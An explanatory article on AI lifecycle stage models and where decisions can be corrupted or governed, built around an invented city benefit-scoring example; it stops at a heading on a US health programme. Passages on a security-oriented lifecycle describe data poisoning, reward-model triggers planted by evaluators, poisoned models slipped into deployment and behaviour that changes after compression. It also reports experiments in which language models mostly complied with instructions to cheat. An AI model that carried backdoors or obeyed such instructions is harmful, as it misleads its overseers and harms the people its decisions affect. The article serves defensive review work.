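# AI lifecycle models: the stages of building and using an AI system, and where decisions go wrong or can be governed

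## What a lifecycle model is, and how a decision can be corrupted

An AI lifecycle model divides the design, building, use and retirement of an AI system into named stages. Governments, standards bodies and researchers write these models because an AI system results from a long series of choices by many people, and anyone who wants to prevent a bad choice, or trace one afterwards, needs to know when each choice is made and who makes it. Published models differ in how many stages they have and where each one begins and ends, but most run from choosing a problem, through data, building and testing, to use and eventual withdrawal.

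An invented city that pays a benefit to some of its residents receives 10,000 applications a year, 5,000 from each of two districts, A and B. In each district, 4% of applications are improper, meaning that the applicant does not qualify, which makes 200 per district and 400 in all. The city has enough inspectors to check 500 applications a year, and it wants a machine-learning model to choose which 500. Choosing at random would catch about 20 improper applications. A perfect model would catch all 400 with 100 inspections to spare, and any real model will catch a number in between. Officials never see the 4% rate directly, because they see only what inspectors find in the applications they check.

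### How a machine-learning system is made and used

In an ordinary computer program, a programmer writes the rules, such as flagging an application if declared income is above a certain figure. In machine learning, developers supply examples and a goal, and an algorithm works out the rule. Köbis, Starke and Rahwan (2021) point out in *Artificial Intelligence as an Anti-Corruption Tool (AI-ACT)* that the result can surprise even the people who programmed it. Supervised learning is the type of machine learning that suits the city's task. U4's *Harnessing artificial intelligence (AI) for anti-corruption*, a guide from an anti-corruption research centre in Norway, describes how human experts label a set of training data and the algorithm uses those labels to classify or predict new cases.

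For the city, the work would go roughly like this. Officials decide that the system should pick out improper applications, and they write that into a contract. Someone gathers records of past applications, each with a label, which is the answer the model will learn to predict. Here the label is an inspector's past conclusion, "proper" or "improper". The learning algorithm repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside the model until its predictions come close to the labels. Developers test several versions on past applications that they kept out of the training data. If the city accepts the result, its staff connect the model to the benefits office's computers. The model then gives every new application a score, and inspectors check the 500 with the highest scores. After that, someone has to check whether the scores stay accurate, retrain the model when they don't, and eventually switch it off.

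A stage is a group of these activities with its own inputs, decisions and outputs. In the data-gathering stage, for example, the office's old files go in, somebody decides which years to use and how to handle missing entries, and a labelled dataset comes out.

An intervention point is a place in the lifecycle where someone with authority can check, change or stop a decision. Some are gates, which work must pass before it moves to the next stage. If the contract bars the model from live use until an outside statistician approves the test results, that approval is a gate. A caseworker's power to overrule the score on a single application is an intervention point but not a gate, because the system keeps running whether or not the caseworker reviews the score.

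Few cities build their own models. The organisation that develops a system or puts it on the market is the provider, and the organisation that uses it is the deployer. A handoff is the transfer of a system, its records and responsibility for it from one team or organisation to another. Handoffs happen between provider and deployer and also within a single firm, and knowledge gets lost in them. For example, the provider's data team may know that one year's inspection records are unreliable, but the benefits office may never hear of it. The large language models behind chatbots tend to involve more handoffs, because developers first train them on vast amounts of unlabelled data and then fine-tune them for particular tasks, and different organisations often do the two jobs.

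### Corrupted decisions and their four causes

A corrupted decision is a choice about an AI system that departs from the system's stated purpose because of error, incentive, abuse of office or tampering. The term covers much more than bribery. Suppose that in the model's first year, 400 of the city's 500 inspections fall in district B. The true rates don't justify that share, and any of the four causes could have produced it.

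It could be an honest error. Past inspectors may have worked mostly in district B, so the records contain more improper cases from there, and a developer may have taken the records at face value. According to U4, critics see a similar problem in Brazil's MARA project, which scores civil servants for their risk of corruption. Its developers trained it on past convictions, so it had examples only of people whom the authorities had caught and punished. The critics say this biases the scores towards staff of agencies with strong internal oversight and misses corruption where nobody was looking. Better data and better testing are the natural remedies, and they have a fair chance of working because the people who made the mistake presumably want to know about it.

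That last condition fails when the cause is an incentive. Say the city pays its provider a fee for every improper application found, and the provider has noticed that paperwork from district B is easier to fault. Nobody has lied or broken a rule. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) cites a real case in which ride-sharing algorithms set to maximise profit prompted drivers to move elsewhere to trigger surge pricing artificially. Hertie School's *How public organisations can use AI in anti-corruption* notes a similar problem for public bodies that buy anti-corruption tools, since their demand is a profitable business opportunity for private IT firms. More testing does little good if the provider runs the tests. The city has to change what it pays for, or have someone with no stake in the results run the tests.

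Abuse of office can also corrupt a decision. For example, a deputy mayor whose voters live in district A might have asked the provider to treat it leniently. This is corruption in the usual sense, which Köbis, Starke and Rahwan (2022), in *The Promise and Perils of using Artificial Intelligence to fight Corruption*, define as "the abuse of entrusted power for private gains". They distinguish public corruption, which ranges from heads of state embezzling funds to traffic police asking for bribes, from private corruption, such as bribes between businesses. A city that buys an AI system is exposed to both, because the provider's engineers also hold entrusted power. The person who ought to stop the bad decision may be the one who made it, so the check has to come from outside that person's chain of command, from independent auditors, protected whistleblowers or prosecutors.

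Finally, someone may have tampered with the system by altering data, code or inputs without authority. A clerk with a login could have deleted the records of improper claims from district A. U4 warns about data poisoning, in which bad actors deliberately corrupt training data, especially where a system keeps learning from data that arrives online. Access controls, logs and protected copies of the data help against tampering, but they don't fix a badly designed fee.

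The causes can overlap. *Bribes for bias* (Köbis, 2023) describes how a doctor could change a few pixels in an image so that a recognition system classifies a harmless mole as cancerous, and then prescribe expensive treatment. That doctor would be both tampering with an input and abusing a position of trust. One cause can also lead to another. In their discussion of MARA, Köbis and colleagues raise the possibility that political agendas drove the prosecutions behind a conviction dataset. If so, a developer who uses the dataset in good faith makes an honest error that passes on somebody else's abuse of office.

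No single term in the literature covers every way a decision can go wrong. "Bias" usually refers to systematic error, whether or not anyone intended it. "Harm" refers to damage from any cause, "corruption" requires an abuse of power, and "attack" requires an attacker. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), for example, lists security vulnerabilities and attacks separately from other risks, covering unauthorised access, data breaches and manipulation that makes a system behave unsafely. Specialists need these narrower terms, but an auditor at the city's benefits office starts with a lopsided list of inspections and doesn't yet know which literature applies. The list alone will rarely settle that, so the auditor also needs the contract, the training data, the access logs and a record of who asked for what.

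### Transparency International's account of "corrupt AI"

The most developed account of the deliberate cases comes from a working paper that Köbis, Starke and Edward-Gill (2022) wrote for Transparency International, an anti-corruption organisation. They introduced the term "corrupt AI", which they defined as "the abuse of AI systems by public power holders for private gain". They argued that power holders can commit this abuse by designing, manipulating or applying AI systems.

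A corruptly designed system has an illicit purpose from the start. HSE, a university in Moscow, gives examples in its summary of the paper, including deepfakes made to discredit an official's opponents and bots that pose as real users to push a political programme. In manipulation, an official has someone alter the code or training data of a system built in the public interest so that it favours chosen people. For instance, a model that predicts survival from COVID-19 could be altered to move selected patients up the queue, or a system could be altered to steer public contracts to one company. The paper calls the systematic version of this algorithmic capture. In corrupt application, officials misuse a system without changing it. The standard example is Pegasus, a spying tool developed to counter terrorism, which officials used to spy on and threaten political opponents, business competitors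 and investigative journalists.

Transparency International's updated paper, *Addressing Corrupt Uses of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), tightened the definition to "the intentional abuse of AI systems for the private benefit of entrusted powerholders". It explicitly excludes the unintended consequences of adopting AI. The new definition drops the word "public", although the paper covers only the public sector. Its examples include models skewed to support a predetermined policy outcome, procurement systems programmed to prefer certain vendors, and systems manipulated to direct funds disproportionately to particular regions or political constituencies. The deputy mayor's favour to district A is a case of the last type.

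Design, manipulation and application form a simple stage model, since they sort abuses largely by when someone makes the corrupt choice. Other work on AI in government uses similar divisions. Transparency International's *Algorithmic transparency and accountability* (2021) recommends building safeguards into each stage of adopting an algorithmic system, from design through building and testing to implementation, and Köbis and colleagues had sorted the problems of anti-corruption tools into input data, algorithmic design and institutional implementation. The design, manipulation and application model is coarse. It has no separate stage for data collection, testing or retirement, and "manipulation" can mean anything from doctoring a training set to changing the code years after release.

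Even so, it is detailed enough to show a gap in the remedies. Köbis and colleagues call for mandatory audits of models, made easier by transparent code and data, and for training programmers in ethics and anti-corruption. Those measures suit corrupt design and manipulation, where an auditor can find evidence in the code or data, but they are weaker against corrupt application. An auditor could read every line of a surveillance tool's code without learning whose telephone an official used it on. Finding that out requires a record of use and someone outside the office who has the right to read it.

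Governments have long digitised services partly to reduce officials' discretion, but Köbis gives four reasons to expect AI to make abuse of office worse: deniability and distance from victims, scale, fewer potential whistleblowers, and secrecy.

The evidence is strongest for deniability and distance. People cheat more readily when they can plausibly deny it and when they don't have to face the person they hurt, and an official who decides on applicants through a hard-to-interpret system has both. Köbis and colleagues later tested part of this in two studies, with 597 and 801 participants. Each participant saw ten die rolls in private and was paid according to the numbers reported, from one cent for a one to six cents for a six. Some reported the rolls themselves, and about 95% of them were honest. Others delegated the reporting to a machine. About 75% of those who had to write an explicit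 rule for each face of the die asked for honest reports, as did about 50% of those who trained the machine by choosing one of three example datasets. When participants only had to set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", about 15% were honest.

Choosing training data and setting an objective are routine decisions in building a model, so the result is troubling for anyone who relies on developers' good intentions. An official who would never write "send the inspectors to district B" might still pick a dataset that has the same effect. But the stakes were a few cents and the participants were not public officials, so the percentages can't be assumed to hold in a benefits office. Deniability can't be the whole explanation, because honesty fell by about twenty points even among people who had to spell out the false report, which the researchers had not expected. And when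 participants wrote instructions in plain language, there was no evidence that they asked a machine to cheat more than they asked a human agent to. The form of the instruction seems to matter more than whether the agent is a machine.

Köbis argues that when decisions move to AI, fewer people are in a position to notice and report corruption, and those who remain may lose the skill of recognising it. In the experiments described above, about half of the human agents told to cheat fully refused, although they would have earned money by complying. The language models overwhelmingly complied, and adding prohibitions to their instructions usually reduced the cheating but did not end it. The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all well behind the systems of late 2026, so the exact rates are out of date. Refusing an order is also different from reporting it. Still, when an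 organisation automates a clerk's job, it loses the safeguard of a person who might refuse.

Automation can also reduce corruption by removing the people who ask for bribes. Købis and colleagues describe a "corruption trap", in which police drop investigations for money and prosecutors choose their targets by political agenda. They see automation as a possible way out, but caution that it gives power to whoever holds the data and the code. China's "Zero Trust" project, which cross-referenced 150 databases to look for corruption among more than 60 million officials, could help expose bribery, but could equally help whoever controls it go after rivals.

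Köbis contrasts bribing a person, which might influence 100 people, with corrupting an algorithm, which can affect millions. Those figures are illustrative. In the city, a bribed caseworker can let through the files on one desk, whereas changing a single setting in the model alters the odds of inspection for all 5,000 applicants in a district, year after year. A distortion that large should also leave a statistical trace that a single favour would not, provided that someone independent can examine the scores and outcomes. Secrecy prevents this, because private firms develop most AI tools and are reluctant to disclose code and training data that they regard as commercially sensitive. Köbis proposes regulation that requires firms and agencies to share the code and data responsibly, with personal details masked, and to give access to civil society and academics as well as state authorities.

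It is hard to say how common deliberate corruption of AI systems is. Köbis wrote in 2023 that most documented harm from AI had so far been unintentional. Deliberate abuse may be rare, or secrecy and deniability may be hiding it. Governments have paid more attention to using AI against corruption than to how AI itself can be corrupted. In December 2025, the parties to the UN Convention against Corruption adopted a declaration in Doha on the opportunities AI offers for preventing and combating corruption. Its preamble acknowledges the need for stronger regulation and human oversight. But the UNCAC Coalition, a civil-society network, found in its *Analysis of CoSP11 Adopted Resolutions* (2026) that no operative paragraph calls on states to ensure either one, and that the declaration makes no commitment to transparency about the AI systems governments buy and use.

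## How the main models divide the work into stages

People who study corruption divided AI abuses into design, manipulation and application. Most lifecycle models, however, came from engineers who wanted their projects to succeed, and auditors and regulators took an interest later. The early models therefore include a lot of detail about work engineers find hard, such as preparing data, but little about who approves a system or switches it off.

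### From data mining to machine learning

Many later models descend from CRISP-DM, the Cross-Industry Standard Process for Data Mining. Data mining means searching an organisation's records for useful patterns, such as the habits of customers who are about to leave. According to *CRISP-DM 1.0* (Chapman, Clinton and colleagues, 2000), DaimlerChrysler, SPSS and NCR conceived the model in late 1996 because every practitioner was learning by trial and error. With funding from the European Commission, the companies tried it on live projects at Mercedes-Benz and the Dutch insurer OHRA, and they consulted an interest group that grew to more than 200 members.

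CRISP-DM has six phases. In business understanding, analysts work out what the client wants and turn it into a technical goal. In data understanding, they collect some data and check its quality, and in data preparation they turn the raw records into the dataset that the algorithm will use. In modelling, they try out and tune several techniques. In evaluation, they check whether the result meets the client's objective, and the phase ends with a decision about whether to use it. Deployment is when the result is used, which may mean anything from writing a report to scoring customers repeatedly. Chapman and colleagues expect teams to move back and forth between phases.

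An auditor can still use much of this. The decision at the end of evaluation is a gate. In the first phase, the analyst has to record the criteria for success and, if they are subjective, who will judge them. At the city's benefits office, this record would show who decided that finding more improper applications mattered more than sparing honest applicants an inspection. Deployment is the weak point, because the customer often carries it out without the analysts, and monitoring appears only as something to plan during deployment. That was reasonable when the product was a report, but a model that chooses 500 households to inspect every year can go wrong long after the analysts have left.

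Microsoft's workflow has nine stages: model requirements, data collection, data cleaning, data labelling, feature engineering, training, evaluation, deployment and monitoring. Feature engineering means choosing or constructing the inputs to a model, such as income divided by household size. *Software Engineering for Machine Learning* (Amershi, Begel and colleagues, 2019) describes the workflow in a study of the company's software teams, based on interviews with 14 people and a survey of 551. Teams at Microsoft already used versions of the workflow, and the researchers organised their questions around it rather than deriving it from the answers. The study is therefore better evidence of what engineers struggle with than of where the boundaries between stages should be.

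This workflow makes monitoring and labelling separate stages, whereas labelling would fall within data preparation in CRISP-DM. Separating labelling is useful because the people who label data are often not the people who clean it. Amershi and colleagues mention engineers, domain experts and paid crowd workers as labellers. At the benefits office, a reviewer who checks only whether the data is clean will not examine how inspectors reached the conclusions that serve as labels. A team can also return from evaluation or monitoring to any earlier stage, for instance to collect new data when current conditions no longer resemble those in the training set.

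However, the workflow starts late. In its first stage, model requirements, designers decide which features of a product machine learning could feasibly provide and which type of model would suit. Somebody has to decide before then whether the city should score its applicants at all. *Towards CRISP-ML(Q)* (Studer, Bui and colleagues, 2020) similarly objects that the workflow does not cover the needs of the business.

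Studer and colleagues, most of them at Mercedes-Benz and the Technical University of Berlin, revised CRISP-DM for machine learning. They kept six phases but changed their contents. They added monitoring and maintenance at the end, because a model in long use loses accuracy as conditions change, sensors age or a software update alters the units of an input. They also attached quality assurance to every task. The project team states its requirements, lists what could go wrong and picks a method to reduce each risk it can't accept. For example, it can have separate teams collect the training and test data, or hold back a final test set and never send it to any partner.

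Studer and colleagues kept the count at six by merging business understanding and data understanding. They chose these two because teams often change their objective once they see what data they have. But the merger can hide that change from a reviewer. Suppose the city's officials set out to find improper applications, discover that they have only the inspectors' past conclusions, and settle for predicting those instead. Under CRISP-DM, the team would write a statement of the objective and later a report on the data, and a reviewer could see that the two don't match. In a merged phase, the team might write down its objective only after the compromise, and its documents would then look consistent. Studer and colleagues require a review of the documents at the end of the phase, but reviewers will miss the compromise unless somebody has kept the earlier drafts.

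### What a bank's employees said was missing

Haakman, Cruz and colleagues (2020) interviewed 17 employees of the bank ING for *AI Lifecycle Models Need To Be Revised*. They asked each employee to describe the stages of a recent project, and their interviewees included data scientists, engineers, managers and risk specialists. They compared the answers with CRISP-DM, Microsoft's nine-stage model and the Team Data Science Process, an older four-stage Microsoft model.

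A study at ING concluded that the three models had overlooked five stages: data collection, feasibility study, documentation, model monitoring and model risk assessment. Feasibility, documentation and risk assessment were missing from all three. Monitoring was missing from CRISP-DM and the four-stage model but not from the nine-stage one, and data collection was missing only from CRISP-DM. "Overlooked" is a little strong, since CRISP-DM does include collecting initial data and planning for monitoring, as tasks inside larger phases. But the work ING's staff described was too large, or too separate, to be covered adequately by a task inside another phase.

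During data collection at ING, a team has to apply for access to sensitive data, and each dataset is rated for how critical it is. Sometimes only part of the team may look at the records, and the others work from a specification of the model. Anyone reviewing such a project would want to know who saw the data and who relied on a colleague's account of it.

The feasibility study ends in a go/no-go decision after the first round of work. Stakeholders ask whether the project solves a business problem, whether it complies with ethical and governance rules, and whether it is worth the cost. They can still stop the project at this point without losing much money. CRISP-DM puts its go/no-go decision at the end of evaluation, after the team has spent most of its money.

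At ING, a specialised team that is independent of the developers assesses risk and reviews critical models more intensively. This comes closest to the outside check that the city lacks, but the assessors did not at first have enough expertise in machine learning to judge the models with confidence. In their periodic reviews, they also work from documents that the developers have written, and an assessor who sees only those documents depends on the developers' honesty. The process is also slow. One interviewee estimated that people spent 70% of their time writing documents to show that their code complied with the rules. Each new version of a model needs new documents and a manual audit, which is poorly suited to models that teams retrain continuously.

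The study covers one bank, ING, in a heavily regulated industry, and two of the four authors worked there. An employee who read the draft objected that ING had no standard method for building machine-learning systems yet, so the findings describe what various teams did rather than an official process. Haakman and colleagues expect documentation to matter in any highly regulated setting but have no evidence from outside ING. They found no retirement stage and attributed this to machine learning being new in finance.

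### How the ISO and the OECD define the lifecycle

Retirement was better established in the standards for ordinary engineering, which follow a system from conception to disposal. The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO/IEC) applied that idea to AI in their vocabulary standard, ISO/IEC 22989, *Information technology* (2022). It has eight stages: inception, design and development, verification and validation, deployment, operation and monitoring, continuous validation, re-evaluation, and retirement. An annex maps them to the OECD's definition.

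A companion standard, ISO/IEC 5338, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — AI system life cycle processes* (2023), sets out processes but prescribes no particular lifecycle. Processes are kinds of work, such as risk management or maintenance, that can happen in more than one stage. Some come unchanged from the standards for ordinary software and systems, others are modified versions, and a few, including data engineering and continuous validation, are specific to AI.

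Separating processes from stages helps with work that doesn't belong at one point in a sequence. Risk management, for example, should continue throughout, and if a model confines it to one stage, teams have an excuse to stop when that stage ends. The standard also lets an organisation set entry and exit criteria for a stage, which would make its boundary a gate, and allows different organisations to own different stages. An organisation that claims to conform but leaves out a process must justify the omission in writing. That rule would help the city's auditor, because a provider would have to produce either validation results or its reasons for having none.

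The earlier standard applied continuous validation to systems that keep learning after release. ISO/IEC 5338 extended it to systems whose models stay fixed. A fixed model can still become inaccurate because the applicants and the rules of the benefit change.

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) was the first intergovernmental standard on AI. The OECD has 38 member countries, most of them rich, and other states can sign up to its recommendations. The original text divided the lifecycle into four phases: "design, data and models", verification and validation, deployment, and operation and monitoring. The first phase was itself a sequence of planning and design, data collection and processing, and model building. Retirement was not a phase, only a decision that could be made at any point during operation and monitoring.

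In May 2024, the OECD replaced this with a single level of seven phases: plan and design; collect and process data; build models or adapt existing ones; test, evaluate, verify and validate; make available for use or deploy; operate and monitor; and retire or decommission. In a report to its Council that April, the OECD (2024) had justified the change by saying that its own later work and that of the US standards agency NIST already used a one-level version, which it considered "substantively the same but clearer".

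The difference matters more to a reviewer than that phrase implies. If a provider reports that it has completed "design, data and models", the city learns that three very different jobs are finished, but not whether anyone checked each of them. With separate phases, it can ask for a sign-off on the data before anyone trains a model on it. The new text also lists adapting existing models, which is how many organisations now build systems, and makes retirement a phase that somebody can plan and pay for. The OECD still describes the phases as iterative and not necessarily sequential.

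### Dividing the work by who is responsible

The models described so far mostly start a new stage when the type of work changes, for example from cleaning data to training a model. This suits project managers, who need to know what comes next. It is less useful to an auditor, who usually wants to know who made a decision, because one stage can involve several people with different powers.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) organises the lifecycle more by responsibility. Its *Audience* (2023), a chapter of the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, adapts an OECD scheme for classifying AI systems. The scheme's dimensions are the system's context of use, its data and input, its model, and its task and output, with people and the planet at the centre. NIST made testing more prominent and linked groups of people, which it calls AI actors, to the parts of the lifecycle.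 It is now revising this first version of the framework.

NIST's *Appendix A* describes who does what at each stage. Design actors set the system's objectives and gather its data. Development actors build the model, deployment actors pilot the system and fit it into the organisation, and operation actors run it and regularly assess its effects. Testers check the assumptions behind the system and its data during design, validate the model during development, test the system in its real setting during deployment, and track errors and incidents during operation. NIST also describes tasks that don't belong to any one stage, including procurement and oversight by senior management.

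NIST considers it best practice to separate the people who build and use a model from those who verify and validate it. The city's provider would not follow this practice if the engineers who built the model also certified its accuracy. A list of stages would not show the problem, because the testing stage would be present and complete.

Testing throughout the lifecycle lets an organisation find faults before the end, but the organisation still has to decide which tests can stop a release. The groups of participants are also broad. NIST lists 14 kinds of participant in design, from data engineers and lawyers to funders and members of affected communities. The list is useful for deciding whom to consult, but an auditor still has to find out which participants made the final decision about the training data.

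The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, designed its model specifically for ethical governance. The institute's *What is the AI Project Lifecycle?* has three stages: project design, model development and system deployment. The stages overlap because the institute sees no clear boundary between, for example, exploring data and preparing it for a model. Different teams and organisations are likely to do the work within each stage, so the institute breaks the stages into 12 tasks.

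The tasks begin with project planning, problem formulation, data extraction or procurement, and data analysis. Next come preprocessing and feature engineering, model selection and training, testing and validation, and reporting. The last four are putting the model into production, user training, system use and monitoring, and updating or removing the model. Reporting and user training are easy to miss in the engineers' models. Reporting covers both the model and how the team developed it, including the sources of its data. User training matters because a caseworker's power to overrule a score is of little use if nobody has explained what the score means. The institute calls the scheme a heuristic device and doesn't expect it to fit every project.

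### Dividing the work by who could tamper with what

Security researchers instead separate two activities if different people could sabotage them in different ways. Batzolis, Drosatos and colleagues (2026) apply this principle in *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems*. For each activity, they consider who could attack it, what the attacker could reach (such as a dataset, a trained model or a signing key), and what kind of access the attacker would need. They start a new stage where a change in any of the three significantly affects security.

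They distinguish four kinds of attacker. External adversaries have no legitimate access and work indirectly, for instance by planting text online that developers will later collect. Insiders, such as annotators, have privileged access to the development work. Supply-chain intermediaries control a model or software on its way from developer to user. End users have valid accounts and abuse the system through its ordinary interface.

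The resulting framework has 32 stages in four layers. The data layer has six, from sourcing data to recording where it came from. The model layer has nine, including pre-training, two kinds of fine-tuning, evaluation, cryptographic signing and red teaming, in which testers attack the model to find its weaknesses. The distribution layer has five, which cover everything between a finished model and a running application, such as registries and updates. The application layer has 12, including retrieving documents, filtering outputs, controlling what an autonomous agent may do, and decommissioning. Batzolis and colleagues think earlier frameworks failed to separate 13 of the 32 stages clearly.

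Batzolis and colleagues use the boundary between supervised fine-tuning and alignment as their worked example. Both adjust a language model after its initial training, and many frameworks treat them as one stage. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on written instructions paired with good responses. In alignment, as Batzolis and colleagues use the word, evaluators compare and rank alternative responses. Developers then typically train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those rankings, and adjust the language model so that its responses score well.

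The researchers treat supervised fine-tuning and alignment as separate stages because they differ on all three criteria: the likely saboteur, the target and the method. In supervised fine-tuning, the likely saboteur is a person who curates the data and slips harmful instructions into the instruction-response pairs. In alignment, the saboteurs are the evaluators or the people who train the reward model, and they would corrupt the rankings or build a hidden trigger into the reward model.

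Separating supervised fine-tuning from alignment changes what a reviewer should look for. Suppose the city adds a chatbot that answers questions about the benefit, and someone on the project wants it to stop telling people that they can appeal. To do this through supervised fine-tuning, that person has to write or edit example answers, and a reviewer could search them for the word "appeal" and notice that it is missing. In the alignment stage, an evaluator can compare pairs of answers from the model and keep choosing the one that leaves out appeals. Any single choice looks like a preference for short answers. To find the pattern, the reviewer would have to compare this evaluator's choices with those of colleagues, or give the reward model pairs of answers that differ only in the sentence about appeals and see which ones score higher. If the lifecycle has a single stage called "fine-tuning",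 the reviewer may ask for the fine-tuning data, receive only written examples that show no problem, and approve the chatbot without seeing the evaluators' choices.

Some risks affect every stage, so Batzolis and colleagues add 12 operational functions that run alongside the layers, such as version tracking and automated testing. An attacker who took over the software that moves models into use could insert a poisoned model, falsify its test records, turn off the filters and silence the alarms. Nine categories of governance bring the total to 53 points where someone could ask about security or accountability.

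Thirty-two stages are a lot for a benefits office. The researchers acknowledge the burden and suggest starting with the four layers and the handoffs between them, then adding the 13 new stages, and adopting the full model only as the organisation gains experience. They also call their principle a guiding heuristic, so another analyst could reasonably draw some boundaries elsewhere. The model synthesises earlier literature, and the three types of attack that they map onto it are illustrations. It is not yet known whether reviewers who use 32 stages catch more sabotage than reviewers who use seven.

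The first of the 32 stages is data sourcing, so the model also has no stage for deciding what a system is for. This probably follows from the principle of basing boundaries on tampering. An official who commissions a surveillance tool to use against rivals doesn't have to break into anything, because they have the authority to set its purpose. Similarly, a provider that responds to a badly designed fee is using only the access the city gave it. Boundaries based on tampering are good at separating attacks, but they can miss incentives and abuse of office.

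### What a merged stage hides

The table sorts the stages of nine models under seven common headings. Some models fit the headings only roughly. "None" means the model has no separate stage or group of tasks for that work.

| Model | Problem framing | Data | Building | Evaluation | Deployment | Monitoring | Retirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRISP-DM, 2000 | Business understanding | Data understanding; data preparation | Modelling | Evaluation | Deployment | Planned within deployment | None |
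| Microsoft workflow, 2019 | Model requirements only | Collection; cleaning; labelling | Feature engineering; training | Evaluation | Deployment | Monitoring | None |
| CRISP-ML(Q), 2020 | Merged with data understanding | Data understanding (merged with framing); data preparation | Modelling | Evaluation | Deployment | Monitoring and maintenance | None |
| OECD, 2019 text | Merged in "design, data and models" | Merged in "design, data and models" | Merged in "design, data and models" | Verification and validation | Deployment | Operation and monitoring | A decision within operation and monitoring |
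| ISO/IEC 22989, 2022 | Inception | None | Design and development | Verification and validation | Deployment | Operation and monitoring; continuous validation; re-evaluation | Retirement |
| NIST, 2023 | Design, merged with data | Design, merged with framing | Development | Testing tasks throughout | Deployment | Operation and monitoring | None |
| OECD, 2024 text | Plan and design | Collect and process data | Build or adapt models | Test, evaluate, verify and validate | Make available or deploy | Operate and monitor | Retire or decommission |
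| Alan Turing Institute | Project planning; problem formulation | Extraction or procurement; analysis; preprocessing | Model selection and training | Testing and validation; reporting | Production; user training | System use and monitoring | Merged with updating |
| Batzolis and colleagues, 2026 | None | 6 stages | 7 stages | 2 stages: evaluation; red teaming | 14 stages, from registry to agent permissions | 2 stages: monitoring; feedback collection | Decommissioning |

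Almost every model has a stage for evaluation, but the word covers different jobs. Haakman and colleagues separate model scoring, in which data scientists measure how well predictions match the known answers, from evaluation, in which business managers and risk assessors judge whether the model is acceptable. Studer and colleagues show how the two can diverge, using the example of a factory that wants to beat a manual failure rate of 3% and so sets a technical target of more than 97% accuracy. The city could not safely set its target this way. Only 4% of its applications are improper, so a model that passed every application as proper would be 96% accurate but catch no improper ones. A reviewer who sees a single tick next to "evaluation" can't tell whether anyone judged if the model was acceptable.

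People can also easily lose track of which version of a model was tested. Developers often compress a finished model to make it cost less to run, for example by storing its numbers less precisely (quantisation). Batzolis and colleagues make compression a separate stage because a model can appear harmless at full precision but behave differently once compressed. If compression is not named as a step between building and deployment, testers may report on the uncompressed model when people use only the compressed one.

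In one of the three deployment patterns that Haakman and colleagues observed at ING, one team built a prototype and another rewrote it for live use, sometimes in a different programming language. Deployment in this pattern includes a handoff and a second round of building. An assessor who approved the prototype would need evidence that the rewritten version gives the same scores to the same applicants.

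Retirement is the stage that the lifecycle models cover least completely. Four of the nine have no place for it, the OECD's 2019 text treats it as a decision within another phase, and the Alan Turing Institute combines it with updating. Combining the two makes some sense, because the same bad monitoring result can lead to either. But a team whose job is to repair an AI model has little reason to recommend scrapping it, and if nobody is responsible for withdrawing the model, the city will probably keep using it until somebody complains.

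## Problem framing: deciding what the system is for

Problem framing is the stage in which an organisation decides what an AI system is for and whether to build it. Only four of the nine lifecycle models compared so far make it a separate stage. Yet a mistake made here is hard to catch later, because the data team collects the data specified, the developers build to the same specification, and the testers measure the model against it.

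### From an aim to a specification

The stage begins with an aim in ordinary language, which for the city might be "stop paying the benefit to people who don't qualify". Somebody then has to decide whether an AI system is a good way to pursue it. In *Understanding and managing the AI lifecycle*, the US General Services Administration (GSA) advises federal teams to settle their objectives and desired outcome before determining whether AI will solve the problem. The answer can be no. If most improper applications come from people who misread the form, the city could rewrite the form instead.

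If the answer is yes, someone has to choose the target, the quantity that the model will predict. One aim usually allows several targets. *From Business Problems to AI Solutions* (Trabelsi, Benzarti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a company that wants to lose fewer customers. It could predict which customers will leave or when they will leave, sort customers into groups, or have a model recommend what to do about each one. Unlike sorting customers into groups, predicting who will leave requires records of who left in the past. The city could similarly predict whether an application is improper or how much it will cost, or look for applications that are merely unusual. The available data will rule out some options, but it can't determine which of the rest the city should want.

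Officials also have to decide what counts as success and who will bear the consequences of errors. Suppose the model finds 200 of the 400 improper applications. Then 300 of the 500 inspections fall on households that did nothing wrong, and 200 improper applications go through. If the city suspends payments during an inspection, honest households lose income because of the model's mistakes, perhaps several weeks' worth. If it keeps paying, the city bears more of the cost. This is a political choice, and if no official makes it, a developer will probably make it by accident while configuring the software.

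The stage ends with a specification, which should state the purpose, the target, the measure of success and the limits on errors. It should also name who approved each of these, so that an auditor can ask them for their reasons.

### How the choice of target changes the city's ranking

The city's records already show whether an inspector flagged an application, so flagging is a readily available target for the system to predict. But officials care about how much money the city wrongly pays out. Ranking people by that amount can reverse the order produced by ranking them by their likelihood of being flagged.

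Suppose applicant P lives in district B, where inspectors have checked 8% of applications like P's, and applicant Q lives in district A, where they have checked only 2% of applications like Q's. In both groups, one application in ten is improper, and inspectors spot every improper application they check. In P's group, improper applications usually contain a small mistake about rent, which costs the city €300 a year. In Q's group, they usually hide a second income and cost €3,000.

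| | P, district B | Q, district A |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an inspector checked a similar application | 8% | 2% |
| Chance that a similar application is improper | 10% | 10% |
| Chance of a flag | 8% × 10% = 0.8% | 2% × 10% = 0.2% |
| Expected money wrongly paid | 10% × €300 = €30 | 10% × €3,000 = €300 |

A model that predicts flags scores P four times as high as Q, although the two are equally likely to have made an improper application. The whole difference comes from where inspectors went in the past. A model that predicts money wrongly paid scores Q far higher than P.

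The second target is better for the city's purpose, but it has problems too. The city knows the amounts only for applications that somebody checked, so it would need to inspect a random sample to measure them accurately. The model would tend to rank large households higher, because a mistake in a large benefit costs more. It would also never identify families that the city underpays, since the target counts only overpayments. Officials may decide that these problems are acceptable, but they can only make that decision if they have noticed them.

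Suppose the city chooses flags, and its developers test the model on a year of records that they kept out of training. The model gives higher scores to applicants from district B, and inspectors did flag more applicants from district B, so the model passes. The test can't reveal that flags are the wrong aim, because it also measures success by flags. Improving the model would only make it copy the inspectors' old habits more closely. To see the problem, someone would have to compare the scores with something other than flags. For instance, inspectors could check 250 randomly chosen applications in each district. They would find about ten improper ones in each, which would be hard to reconcile with the model's higher scores for district B.

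### A US health programme that predicted cost

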